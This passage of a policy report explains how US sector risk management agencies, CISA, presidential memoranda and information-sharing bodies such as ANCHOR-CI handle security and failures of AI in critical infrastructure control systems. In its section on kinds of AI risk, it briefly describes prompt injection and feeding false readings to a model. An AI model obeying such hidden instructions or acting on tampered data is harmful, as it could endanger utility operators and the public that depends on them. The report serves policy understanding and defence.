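# Securing AI in Critical Infrastructure: Sector Risk Management Agencies and Responsibility for AI Failures

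## Critical infrastructure, its sectors and its control systems

Critical infrastructure is the United States government's term for systems the country cannot do without for long, such as power grids, waterworks, hospitals and payment networks. Private companies own and run much of it. Federal policy divides it into 16 sectors, each with a lead agency, called a sector risk management agency, that coordinates security with the operators but often has no power to give them orders. Operators have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) in the equipment that controls pumps, valves and breakers, and to advise the people who monitor that equipment. If one of these AI systems fails, it may harm people who have never heard of its supplier. The central questions are who was responsible for preventing the failure, who is accountable for it and who pays. These questions are harder to answer when one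 supplier serves operators in several sectors.

Congress defined critical infrastructure in October 2001 as part of the USA PATRIOT Act, the counterterrorism law that followed the attacks of 11 September. Under the U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* section, the term covers systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", so vital to the country that their "incapacity or destruction" would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, public health or safety, or any combination of these. The test is how much harm the loss would do, regardless of whether, for example, a saboteur or a software fault stopped a city's water pumps. On a plain reading, "virtual" includes software. In the same section, Congress set the aim that disruptions be rare, brief, confined to a small area and as harmless as possible, and called for government and private organisations to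 pursue it in partnership.

The division into 16 sectors comes from presidential policy. A White House memorandum of April 2024 kept the number unchanged, as the law firm Wiley noted in *New White House Policy Previews Increased Cybersecurity Oversight and Regulation* (2024). The official list, in CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which coordinates the work across all of them), is alphabetical, but the sectors are easier to take in by what they do:

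- Energy and water: energy; nuclear reactors, materials and waste; dams; water and wastewater.
- Data: communications; information technology.
- Production: chemical; critical manufacturing; food and agriculture; defense industrial base.
- Services: healthcare and public health; emergency services; financial services; transportation systems; government services and facilities.
- Places where the public gathers, such as stadiums: commercial facilities.

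AI is not a sector of its own, but *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) described a proposal to make it one.

### Assets and functions

A government can protect critical infrastructure by listing the most important assets and guarding them. It can also identify the services that must continue and make sure that losing any one asset does not stop them. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a background paper for members of Congress, traces the first approach to Second World War bombing planners, who searched for the few factories whose destruction would bring down an enemy's economy. They had trouble finding such factories. Bombs often hit their targets without stopping the war economy, which could work around the damage.

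American officials ran into a similar difficulty sixty years later. In 2003 the new Department of Homeland Security listed 160 assets of national importance. Congress pressed for more, and the list grew to 1,849 later that year. The department then asked states and territories to nominate assets, and accepted every nomination except duplicates. By January 2006 its National Asset Database held 77,069 entries. The department's Office of Inspector General reported in *Progress in Developing the National Asset Database* (2006) that these included petting zoos, a bean festival, a mule parade, a doughnut shop and 1,305 casinos. Indiana had more entries than any other state, and 50 percent more than New York. California had entered the San Francisco Bay Area's whole rapid transit system as one item, while New York had entered 739 stations separately.

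The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that department officials described the database as an inventory from which they would draw shorter lists of critical assets, and that they had already drawn up one of about 600. This is a fair answer to ridicule over entries such as petting zoos. It is a weaker answer to another of the auditors' findings, that the database could not hold information about systems, as opposed to the sites that make them up. A record that requires a street address and map coordinates works well enough for a substation but poorly for software that runs in two hundred plants.

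Congress tightened the process in 2007 and required a separate, classified list of the most important assets. By May 2021 that list had 1,404 entries, 88 of them in the top tier. According to the Congressional Research Service, CISA and other intended users told federal auditors in 2022 that the results were of little use.

CISA had already tried organising infrastructure by function in April 2019, when it published 55 "national critical functions" and presented them as a move away from a "sector-specific lens" (CISA, 2019). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counts nine functions under "connect", nine under "distribute", 24 under "manage" and 13 under "supply". It says their purpose is to help work out how one failure may spread across sectors. The functions in CISA's *National Critical Functions Set* include generating electricity,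 supplying water, providing medical care and maintaining access to medical records. A hospital depends on all four but controls only some of them.

CISA's definition of a function also differs from the 2001 statute in a way that matters for AI. The statute refers to "incapacity or destruction", while CISA's definition refers to "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction". A treatment plant that keeps running but doses its water wrongly because of bad advice from a model is dysfunctional, even though it is neither incapacitated nor destroyed in the ordinary sense of those words.

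Federal practice still mixes functions and lists, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 2024 memorandum moved partly back towards lists when it required CISA to identify "systemically important entities", organisations whose infrastructure could cause nationally significant harm that spreads if it malfunctioned.

### Operational technology

Many of these functions depend on computer-controlled machines. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes any programmable device that interacts with the physical environment or manages a device that does. The term therefore covers building automation and site access controls as well as industrial machinery, and NIST notes that OT is present in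 every kind of critical infrastructure.

A pump that lifts treated water into a storage tank above a town can illustrate the parts of a control system. A sensor in the tank measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller, a small rugged computer in a cabinet near the pump. Many times a minute, the controller runs a short program that compares the level with two limits an engineer has set. It starts the pump if the water is below the lower limit and stops it if the water is above the upper one. In the control room, an operator sees the water level on a screen, along with a light that shows whether the pump is running. She can change the limits or take over the pump herself.

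The tank also has a second switch near the top, with its own sensor and wiring. If the water gets that high, the switch cuts power to the pump, whatever the controller's program is doing or the operator's screen shows. Engineers keep this safety shutdown separate so that a broken sensor, a bad program or a mistaken command can overfill the tank only if the shutdown fails too.

A real plant has hundreds of such loops, and engineers commonly draw the network that joins them as a stack of layers called the Purdue model. The table follows the version in joint guidance on AI in operational technology from CISA and the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), and uses the town's pump as the example.

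| Level | What sits there | In the pump's case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors, and the actuators that move things | Level sensor, pump motor |
| 1 | Local controllers | Programmable logic controller |
| 2 | Local supervision, including operators' screens | Control-room screen |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision, including stores of past readings | Years of levels and running hours for all the town's pumps |
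| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Billing, purchasing, email |

Readings travel up the stack while commands travel down, and the lower a fault occurs, the more directly it affects physical equipment. Operators generally try to keep their strongest barrier between level 3 and level 4, so that an infected office computer cannot reach a controller. AI puts some strain on that barrier because a model that learns from plant readings may run on the business network or on a supplier's computers, so the readings have to cross it. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that gathering such data in one place also creates a risk, because a thief could use it to plan a more precise attack on the plant.

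When an email server fails, people lose work, but when an OT controller fails, a tank may overflow or the wrong amount of a chemical may go into the water. The joint guidance gives dams, wastewater treatment and traffic control as examples of systems that can hurt people or damage property, and it uses "safety" to mean only physical safety of this kind. It uses "security" to mean protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A plant can therefore be secure but still unsafe, for example because a model has incorrectly estimated the state of a machine.

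Plants also keep their control systems longer than offices keep their computers. An office replaces its computers every few years, whereas a plant may keep a controller for decades, roughly as long as the machine it runs, so new AI software often has to work with devices whose designers did not anticipate it. Control systems are also harder to stop for updates. A water utility cannot turn off a town's supply to test a new version of a model, and some industrial processes are risky to shut down and restart. An update that an office would install overnight by restarting a server can wait months for the next planned outage.

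### Kinds of AI and kinds of AI risk

"AI" covers several technologies here, which tend to be used at different levels of the plant. Predictive machine learning uses patterns in past data to make estimates, such as whether a generator is likely to fail within the next 30 days. A large language model writes replies to requests made in ordinary language, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. An AI agent uses models of either kind to choose and carry out actions, such as ordering a spare part or changing a maintenance schedule, without waiting for a person.

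According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3, close to the machinery, and language models at levels 4 and 5, in the business offices. Engineers have used predictive methods such as machine learning and statistical forecasting in infrastructure for many years.

People also use the phrase "AI risk" for three quite different dangers to infrastructure. The town's pump can illustrate each of them.

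- **Attacks carried out with AI.** An intruder has a language model write the code that breaks into the water utility's network. The utility may own no AI at all, and it needs much the same defences as it would against any other intruder.
- **Attacks on an AI system.** The utility has installed a model that forecasts demand and sets the pump's schedule, and an intruder feeds the model false readings. If the utility uses a language model, the intruder might instead hide instructions in a document that the model will process, a technique called prompt injection.
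- **AI failures.** There is no intruder. The forecasting model learned from ten mild summers, a heatwave arrives, the forecast comes out too low and the tank runs dry in the afternoon.

The discussion below mainly concerns attacks on AI systems and AI failures. In both cases, an operator chose to install AI and a supplier provided it, which raises the questions of which of them should have prevented the harm and what any agency could have required of either. It may take an investigation to tell an attack from a failure, because a tank that ran dry after someone tampered with the readings looks the same from the control room as one that ran dry because of a poor forecast.

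The joint guidance puts less emphasis on attackers than public discussion does. Its table of AI risks in operational technology has ten rows, only one of which is headed "Cybersecurity Risks". The other nine describe problems that can arise without an attacker, such as poor data, loss of accuracy over time, false alarms and operators who rely too much on the model.

It is less clear whether institutions that developed to deal with attackers are suited to failures that no attacker caused, and their history offers evidence for both views. In 2001 the White House budget office treated infrastructure protection as a separate mission from counterterrorism because infrastructure faced many other hazards, such as equipment failure and human error. It estimated that the two missions overlapped in less than half a percent of a $2.6 billion budget request. According to the Congressional Research Service,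 infrastructure protection largely became a counterterrorism mission after the September 11 attacks, and the request for 2004 rose to $12.2 billion. Hurricane Katrina, which overwhelmed the levees of New Orleans in 2005, drew attention back to other hazards. A 2013 presidential directive then called for infrastructure that could withstand and recover from "all hazards", which on any ordinary reading includes faulty AI models.

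## What a sector risk management agency is and what it can do

If an AI model gave bad advice in a water plant, the federal agency most directly concerned would be the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which leads the water sector. For a hospital, it would be the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Both are sector risk management agencies (SRMAs). The statutory definition, repeated in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (NSM-22, 2024), describes an SRMA as a federal department or agency, "designated by law or Presidential directive", that supplies institutional knowledge and specialised expertise about a sector. An SRMA also leads, facilitates or supports the sector's programmes "in the all-hazards environment", in coordination with the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

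That definition does not make the agency a regulator, a body that can set binding rules and punish breaches. Some SRMAs have those powers under other laws, which vary considerably by sector. Anyone asking which agency could have stopped an AI failure has to distinguish an agency's role as an SRMA from any role it has as a regulator.

### How the role developed

The role is older than its present name. In 1998 President Clinton issued Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63), which assigned each main infrastructure sector a lead agency to work with industry and set a goal of eliminating significant vulnerabilities within five years. The Congressional Research Service traces the voluntary model to this directive. Under that model, owners assess and reduce the risks to their own property, while the government offers information and incentives and generally avoids mandates. Progress was slow,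 and in December 2000 a commission that Congress set up to study terrorist threats found the new industry information centres "still embryonic". The White House official in charge of coordination had no authority over programmes or budgets.

After the September 11 attacks, Congress created DHS, and in December 2003 President George W. Bush issued Homeland Security Presidential Directive 7 (HSPD-7). The directive required agencies to identify critical assets and protect them from deliberate attack. The lead agencies became "sector-specific agencies". In February 2013, President Obama replaced HSPD-7 with Presidential Policy Directive 21 (PPD-21), the "all hazards" directive, which put more weight on keeping services running and less on listing assets.

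Each of these was a presidential document that the next president could rewrite. Congress then put the agencies' responsibilities into law through the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2021. The act also introduced the current name, according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes the US Code. NSM-22 replaced PPD-21 in April 2024. It kept the sectors and their lead agencies but differed on how far the government should rely on persuasion.

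### The duties in the statute

The responsibilities are in section 665d of title 6 of the US Code, which FindLaw reproduces in full as it stood in January 2024. An SRMA must carry out six kinds of work in coordination with the director of CISA:

1. Support risk management. The agency runs programmes that help operators identify, understand and reduce threats, vulnerabilities and risks to their systems, and it recommends security measures.
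2. Assess the sector's risk. It identifies and ranks risks, considering physical security and cybersecurity, and supports the national assessments that DHS leads.
3. Coordinate the sector. It acts as the day-to-day federal contact and chairs the sector's government coordinating council, a standing group of public bodies.
4. Facilitate information sharing. It helps operators and agencies exchange information about security threats, finds out what intelligence operators need, keeps CISA's director informed and gives DHS information about the sector every year.
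5. Support incident management. It helps with response and restoration during or after a security incident, and assists CISA's cyber response on request.
6. Contribute to emergency preparedness. It plans with operators for natural disasters, terrorism and other man-made emergencies, and takes part in exercises.

The duties section 665d gives SRMAs are mostly to "support", "facilitate", "coordinate" and "recommend". Suppose an EPA official thinks a utility's chemical-dosing model is unsafe. Under the section, she can tell the utility so, recommend a test and invite its engineers to an exercise. If the utility declines, the section gives her no power to inspect it, demand documents or impose a fine. Congress did direct SRMAs to use their "authorities under applicable law" in this work, so an agency can use regulatory powers it has under another statute, but section 665d adds none.

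The duties also fit attacks on AI systems better than they fit AI failures. The information-sharing duty concerns "physical security and cybersecurity threats", and the incident duty concerns a "security incident". On an ordinary reading, a demand forecast that goes wrong in a heatwave is neither. The duty to help operators with "threats, vulnerabilities, and risks" is wider, and emergency planning covers man-made disasters of any kind, so an agency that wanted to advise operators about unreliable models could easily find the authority. The text less clearly requires the agency to collect reports of models that failed without an attacker, and without such reports the agency may not learn that two utilities have had the same problem.

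### Which agency leads which sector

NSM-22 lists the current lead agencies, which Congress did not name in section 665d. The table below shows that list beside a count of binding rules. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) found that 37 agencies had issued 117 regulations that place cybersecurity requirements on private companies, and it sorted the regulations by sector.

| Sector | Lead agency | Sector's own cybersecurity regulations, as counted by GAO |
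|---|---|---|
| Chemical | DHS | None found |
| Commercial facilities | DHS | None found |
| Communications | DHS | 8 |
| Critical manufacturing | DHS | None found |
| Dams | DHS | None found |
| Defense industrial base | Department of Defense | 5 |
| Emergency services | DHS | None found |
| Energy | Department of Energy | 19 |
| Financial services | Department of the Treasury | 19 |
| Food and agriculture | Department of Agriculture and HHS | 1 |
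| Government services and facilities | DHS and General Services Administration | None found |
| Healthcare and public health | HHS | 17 |
| Information technology | DHS | 15 |
| Nuclear reactors, materials and waste | DHS | 3 |
| Transportation systems | DHS and Department of Transportation | 22 |
| Water and wastewater | EPA | None found |

Another eight regulations apply to two sectors or to all of them. These counts are rough. GAO cautioned that its search may have missed some rules, and cybersecurity is often a minor provision in a longer regulation. The counts also depend on how rules are assigned to sectors. A federal safety rule for hydroelectric projects, for example, is listed under energy but could have been listed under dams.

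Even allowing for that, the regulations are spread very unevenly across sectors. Seven of the 16 sectors, including water, have no cybersecurity regulation of their own on the list. Where rules exist, the lead agency may have had no part in writing them. For example, all the communications entries come from the Federal Communications Commission, although DHS leads that sector.

DHS leads eight sectors alone and two jointly. CISA carries out this role for the eight, according to its *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*. It also does so for elections, which federal policy treats as a subsector of government facilities.

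### Lead agencies and regulators

Nuclear power separates the two roles most clearly. DHS leads the sector through CISA, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent body that licenses reactors, oversees how its licensees protect them. If a reactor's owner wants a model to decide when the cooling pumps need maintenance, CISA can publish advice on such models and ask what precautions the owner has taken, while the NRC can make those precautions a condition of running the plant. If the model later failed, the NRC would be the agency that could have required more testing.

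A president's influence over the two bodies also differs. In NSM-22, President Biden told federal departments and agencies to use any regulatory powers they had to set minimum security requirements. The memorandum's definition of "Federal departments and agencies" excludes independent regulatory agencies, so this instruction did not apply to the NRC. In a separate paragraph on the commission, Biden described its existing oversight of licensees and asked it to collaborate with other agencies "as appropriate".

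In the chemical sector, the lead agency was once also a regulator. CISA ran the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a programme of binding security rules with its own inspectors, until July 2023, when Congress let the legal authority expire. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but the bill stalled in the Senate. According to the Congressional Research Service, CISA then encouraged plants to keep their existing measures and offered them voluntary help, and its budget proposal for 2026 would have phased out the inspectors' posts. CISA remained the sector's lead agency, with the same duties as an SRMA, but it could no longer order plants to do anything under the programme.

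### The pipeline case

Lead agencies can fail to act even when they have the power to do so. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the part of DHS best known for screening airline passengers, has had authority over pipeline security since 2001 but for years relied on voluntary cybersecurity guidelines. In May 2021 criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the East Coast. The company shut its pipeline for several days as a precaution, and drivers in several states queued for petrol.

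TSA issued its first binding cybersecurity directive for pipelines later that month. The law that created the agency already allowed it to issue such directives without the public notice and comment that a regulation normally requires.

The arrangement still looked provisional in 2026. GAO listed a reissued version of the 2021 directive among the rules in force that year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, TSA had proposed a permanent regulation covering pipelines, railways and buses but had not finalised it.

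Pipelines also don't fit neatly into one sector. Federal descriptions place them under transportation, which DHS and the Department of Transportation lead together, but oil and gas distribution falls under energy, which the Department of Energy leads. A pipeline company buying an AI leak detector could therefore be unsure which department's advice to follow.

The 2021 pipeline shutdown suggests that when an agency says it could only advise, it may have chosen not to use stronger powers, so it is worth checking what powers it held at the time. Because the shutdown began with an attack on office computers, the timing of TSA's directive shows how quickly the agency responded to an attacker. It doesn't show whether TSA would act as quickly after a faulty model closed a pipeline.

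### CISA as national coordinator

CISA leads eight sectors itself and coordinates the work of all the SRMAs. Its director is the National Coordinator for the Security and Resilience of Critical Infrastructure. The coordinator analyses risks that cross sectors, reviews the guidance and requirements that lead agencies propose, and advises on whether the list of sectors should change. In NSM-22, President Biden ordered CISA to run the coordinator's office separately from its own sector work.

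CISA coordinates the other agencies but does not command them. The agencies settle differences by consensus in the Federal Senior Leadership Council, and they take disputes they cannot settle to the National Security Council at the White House. If CISA concluded that one forecasting model was causing problems in both the power and water sectors, it could analyse the problem and propose a common response, but the Department of Energy and EPA would decide how to use their own authority.

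CISA has few powers over private operators either. It can order federal civilian agencies to fix flaws in their own computers. It can also require an internet provider to identify the customer behind a vulnerable system, but it can only warn that customer. In 2022 Congress told CISA to make infrastructure companies report serious cyber incidents, and in July 2026 the agency was still working on the final rule. It was also short of staff and rebuilding after cuts, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

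### Emergency orders

An emergency authority gives an official much stronger powers, but only for a limited time and under conditions set by law. The Secretary of Energy, whose department is the lead agency for the energy sector, has such an authority over the electricity grid. During a declared grid security emergency, the Secretary can order the companies that run critical electric infrastructure to take specified measures. The Secretary has full discretion over which equipment counts as critical, though the law provides for consultation with Canadian and Mexican authorities, among others.

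The Congressional Research Service lists four causes of such an emergency: a cyber intrusion, an electromagnetic pulse attack, a geomagnetic disturbance (a solar storm that induces currents in power lines) and a physical attack. A blackout caused partly by a model that misjudged demand fits none of these, because it involves neither an attacker nor a solar storm. The power might apply if an intruder had tampered with the model. At the start of an incident, people may not know whether the model was tampered with or simply wrong, and the Secretary's legal authority to act could depend on the answer.

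The Secretary also has an emergency power under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to order generation and connections during an electricity shortage. It can apply regardless of what caused the shortage, so it is the more promising of the two after an AI failure. But its purpose is to get electricity to customers. Neither power is designed for deciding in advance whether a grid operator should install the model, which is a regulator's job.

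### The 2024 turn towards minimum requirements

With NSM-22, President Biden tried to make more of the system binding. He wrote that voluntary approaches had "meaningfully mitigated risk over the past decade" but had not done enough. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024) describes this as a shift away from Clinton-era policy, which had avoided compulsory measures.

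Under the plan, each SRMA would assess the risks in its sector every two years and set out in writing how to manage them. As necessary, it would draw up minimum security and resilience requirements and work with regulators to put them into effect. Where existing law did not give the government enough power, the agency would draft a request to Congress. Agencies could also attach conditions to grants, loans and purchases. A utility that no agency can order to test its software might agree to test it in return for federal money.

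The phrase "consistent with their authorities" recurs in these instructions and reflects a limit on what a memorandum can do. A president can tell agencies to use their existing powers, but only Congress can give them new powers over private companies. This made the agencies' review important, because they were to identify the most serious gaps in the government's ability to require and enforce minimum standards and propose legislation to fill them. President Biden gave them 270 days, so the review was due on 25 January 2025, five days after he left office.

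The memorandum also left operators with "primary responsibility" for managing most risks to their own assets, with the government supporting and guiding them. It required each SRMA to name a senior official who would be accountable for whether the agency did its sector work. It provided nothing for households or businesses harmed by a failure.

### Systemically important entities

NSM-22 directed CISA to list systemically important entities, which are organisations that "own, operate, or otherwise control" critical infrastructure whose disruption or malfunction could cause nationally significant, cascading harm. The list replaced a narrower one, ordered by President Obama in 2013, of infrastructure at high risk from cyberattack. Because the new list names organisations, a company with equipment in two hundred places can appear as a single entry.

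The list helps federal agencies decide who should get information and help first, and regulators "will consider" it, where appropriate, when they set risk management requirements. Being listed does not in itself oblige a company to do anything. CISA reported that it had begun work on the list, but the memorandum set no deadline for it and, as the Congressional Research Service noted, no specific method for ranking assets.

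It is unclear whether the definition covers AI suppliers. A firm whose model advises water utilities does not own or operate their pumps, and it is debatable whether the firm "otherwise controls" them if a human operator can ignore the advice. The case for control is stronger if the model sends commands directly to the equipment. The firm might also qualify because its own systems could count as critical infrastructure, since the information technology sector already includes software developers and service providers. CISA could settle the matter by listing the firm, but the government does not publish the list, so a utility could not find out whether its supplier was on it.

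### The review since 2025

On 18 March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14239, "Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness", which calls on state and local governments to take more responsibility for preparing for and withstanding disruptions. According to *Responsibility for critical infrastructure security shifts* (2025), an article from the security company Barracuda, the president's national security adviser had 90 days to produce a national resilience strategy and 180 days to review all critical infrastructure policies. The review was to recommend which policies to revise, rescind or replace. The 180-day deadline passed in September 2025, and in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that the policy documents meant to carry out the order were still not available.

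The case for the shift is that local people understand local infrastructure. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025) states, "Local leaders and citizens know their needs best". The argument has some merit, since a town's water system serves the town, and a state official is more likely than a federal one to have visited it.

The states' record suggests that they need more than local knowledge to do this work. When DHS asked them to nominate critical assets, some declined because of the cost and technical difficulty. Several told federal auditors that they lacked the expertise to model how complex systems might fail. Judging whether an AI model is safe to connect to a control system takes at least as much expertise, and a fault in widely used software may look like a minor local problem in each state where it occurs. State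 cybersecurity officials told reporters in September 2025 that they were getting less help from CISA's regional offices. States may be able to take on the work if they have money and specialists, but the order alone doesn't provide them.

The administration also changed the partnership with industry in March 2025, when DHS ended the legal framework for confidential meetings between agencies and operators. DHS has since proposed a successor (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*).

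None of this repealed section 665d. A president cannot cancel a statutory duty by executive order, and the section's opening provisions read the same in CustomsMobile's *Sector Risk Management Agencies*, a copy last checked in April 2026. But the agencies must carry out their duties consistently with presidential directives, which gives a president considerable room to decide what they work on. The current list of lead agencies also comes from NSM-22, which a president can withdraw without asking Congress. If a president withdrew it without a replacement, the duties would still be law, but it might be unclear which agency owed them in some sectors.

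In March 2026 the White House published *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*. One of its six pillars is streamlining cyber regulation to reduce the burden on companies, whereas the Biden administration's NSM-22 had called for more requirements. The two aims are partly compatible, since NSM-22 also called for agencies to remove conflicts between their rules. Of the 117 regulations GAO identified, 48 require companies to report cyber incidents, and a financial firm may have to comply with several of 15 such rules. This duplication is a reason to streamline regulation in heavily regulated sectors, but it matters little in a sector such as water, where GAO found no sector-specific rule.

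As of July 2026, the administration had not published plans for carrying out the strategy, so the strategy's practical effect was hard to judge. GAO concluded that the roles of the agencies involved remained unclear. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office responsible for coordinating cyber regulation, had not answered GAO's questions.

There is no sign that the president has revoked or replaced NSM-22 as of early December 2026. It appears to be formally in force but largely inactive. CISA officials told GAO that the executive branch paused work under the memorandum after Executive Order 14239. The memorandum was still under review in June 2026, by which time its text had disappeared from the White House's public website. The review was continuing in August, according to the Bureaucracy Times blog post *The Directive That Vanished While Everyone Kept Filing the Paperwork*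 (2026), which cites a footnote in a later GAO report. In late November, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a coordinated effort to modernise federal systems, which may or may not lead to a new directive. Until one appears, an SRMA that wants to set requirements for AI in its sector has to rely on whatever powers its own statutes provide.

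## How agencies and operators share information, and whether voluntary coordination works

Section 665d gives a lead agency no power to demand information, so the agency depends on operators to tell it about an insecure controller or a faulty model. Federal policy encourages operators to share this information through standing forums and legal protections, several of which lapsed or changed in 2025 and 2026.

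An engineer at a water utility might find that the software that forecasts demand and schedules the pumps accepts tank readings from any device on the network, so an intruder could feed it false levels. If nobody had done so yet, reporting the flaw would probably be voluntary, even under CISA's unfinished rule on mandatory incident reporting.

### The route of a report

The engineer would probably start with WaterISAC, the water sector's information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). An ISAC is a membership body, usually run by industry, that collects and circulates threat information, runs an operations center and holds exercises. The Congressional Research Service reported that the ISACs' national council listed 24 members in July 2025. WaterISAC could warn other utilities without naming the one that found the flaw. Its bulletins carry a label showing how widely readers may share them.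 For example, WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) is labeled "TLP:CLEAR", which allows unlimited circulation. A warning about an unrepaired flaw would normally have a stricter label.

The utility's lawyer may worry that the supplier might sue over the disclosure, and may also worry about competition law, which makes companies wary of discussing a supplier they share. The 2015 information-sharing law addresses both concerns by protecting companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators of a cyber threat with each other or with the federal government (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

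If many utilities use the software, the coordinating councils deal with the flaw. Each sector has two: a sector coordinating council of operators and trade associations, which organises and governs itself, and a government coordinating council of federal, state and local bodies, which EPA chairs for water. The ISAC handles the technical warning, while the councils can meet together to discuss how many utilities have the problem, whether small ones can fix it and what EPA should advise.

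These meetings need a different legal protection. The Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires public notice, open meetings, balanced membership and public records when a group of outsiders gives the government collective advice. Few utilities would describe an unrepaired flaw under those conditions. Congress allowed DHS to exempt advisory bodies from the act, and in 2006 the department used that power to set up the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), the framework under which the councils met. CIPAC could meet in private, but DHS's *The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC)* (2011) told the public how to obtain the membership list and gave information about recent meetings.

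The utility can also send its findings to CISA, which houses the national cybersecurity centre that Congress established in the U.S. Code's *National cybersecurity and communications integration center* section. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA official points out that the open-meeting exemption does not protect records from Freedom of Information Act requests, although many believe it does. Under a 2002 law, a separate programme, Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, shields information that operators give DHS in good faith from such requests, from lawsuits and from regulatory action.

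That protection weakens accountability. If an intruder later used the flaw to overfill the tank, flooded neighbours might struggle to obtain the submission in which the utility described the danger.

Suppose the same supplier also sells forecasting software to power companies and hospitals. CISA is best placed to notice that the flaw affects several sectors. It can have the flaw added to Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that CISA funds. It can also raise the flaw with the other lead agencies in the Federal Senior Leadership Council, whose charter, published by CISA (2024), provides for regular briefings on work that crosses sectors. The heads of the sector coordinating councils have their own cross-sector council. A hospital engineer might hear of the flaw from HHS, the health sector's ISAC or the catalogue, if someone at each stage had time to pass it on.

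An AI failure is harder to fit into this system. If the software is secure but forecasts badly in hot weather, the utility can still tell WaterISAC. But a poor forecast is hard to describe as an indicator of a cyber threat, so the 2015 law may not protect the utility if the supplier objects. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat intelligence. He told Roll Call that the existing definitions could arguably cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but he wanted Congress to update them. He suggested adding distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its outputs, but that change would not cover poor forecasts.

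### From CIPAC to ANCHOR-CI

DHS terminated CIPAC on 13 March 2025, citing an executive order on shrinking the federal bureaucracy. It closed several other advisory bodies at the same time, including one on AI safety and security. The coordinating councils could continue, but they lost their legal basis for advising the government in private.

Some operators responded by sharing less with the government. The oil and gas sector stopped giving it the sector's cyber working group findings, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. Smart Cities Dive reported that representatives of several industries also described pulling back from sensitive subjects. In the same month, the administration cancelled federal funding for the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local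 governments. The Congressional Research Service put the loss at half of the centre's operating budget for the rest of the fiscal year.

In April 2025 Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, promised to reinstate CIPAC. Its replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), came only on 1 July 2026, under her successor, Markwayne Mullin.

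| | CIPAC, 2006–2025 | ANCHOR-CI, since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-meeting rules | Exempt | Exempt |
| Protection from liability | Accounts differ | Accounts differ |
| Main councils | Organised mostly by sector | Sector, cross-sector, industry and regional |
| Choice of industry members | Industry chose its own | CISA's director approves them; lead agencies can recommend |
| Duration | DHS renewed the charter several times, most recently in 2024 | Two years, renewable without limit |

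CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* quotes the DHS notice that exempts ANCHOR-CI from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, including its open-meeting requirements. ANCHOR-CI's liability protections are less clear. Smart Cities Dive reported that the new framework lacks liability protections that CIPAC contained, and officials at the health and water ISACs told the publication they were worried about this. FDD, however, believes ANCHOR-CI preserves CIPAC's legal protections.

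They may mean different things by the phrase. The protections FDD describes are exemptions from the advisory committee rules, and those did carry over. The former CISA official writing in CyberScoop also lists only such exemptions in explaining what CIPAC provided. On that reading, operators' protection from lawsuits came mainly from the 2002 and 2015 laws, and replacing CIPAC did not change it. Even so, people who used the old framework for years believed it gave them more. A company lawyer who is unsure which account is right will probably advise the company to share less.

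The water ISAC's official also disliked ANCHOR-CI's two-year term. DHS can renew it any number of times, as it renewed CIPAC's charter, so the limit may matter less than it seems. A larger weakness is that ANCHOR-CI, like CIPAC, was never written into law by Congress. A secretary could end CIPAC abruptly for that reason, and ANCHOR-CI is exposed to the same risk because it also rests on a DHS notice.

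The new councils suit a shared AI supplier better than the old ones did. Under a structure organised by sector, the maker of the forecasting software would probably have belonged with information technology companies, while its customers met elsewhere. A cross-sector or industry council could include both. The former CISA official suggests a council on AI threats and another on operational technology that would include equipment makers and software providers. CISA will decide whether to create either. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* notes that operators did not yet know how CISA would choose members or which councils would come first.

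Giving CISA's director the final say over membership could help the agency assemble the right people quickly. It could also make operators more cautious, since the director can remove members. FDD recommends that CISA publish its eligibility rules and let sectors nominate their own representatives, because companies share more information when they trust how members are chosen.

### The status of the 2015 information-sharing law

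Published accounts give different expiry dates for the law because Congress keeps moving the date:

- The original authority expired on 30 September 2025.
- Congress revived it in November 2025 through a stopgap spending act.
- A further spending act extended it to 30 September 2026, the date the Congressional Research Service gave in March.
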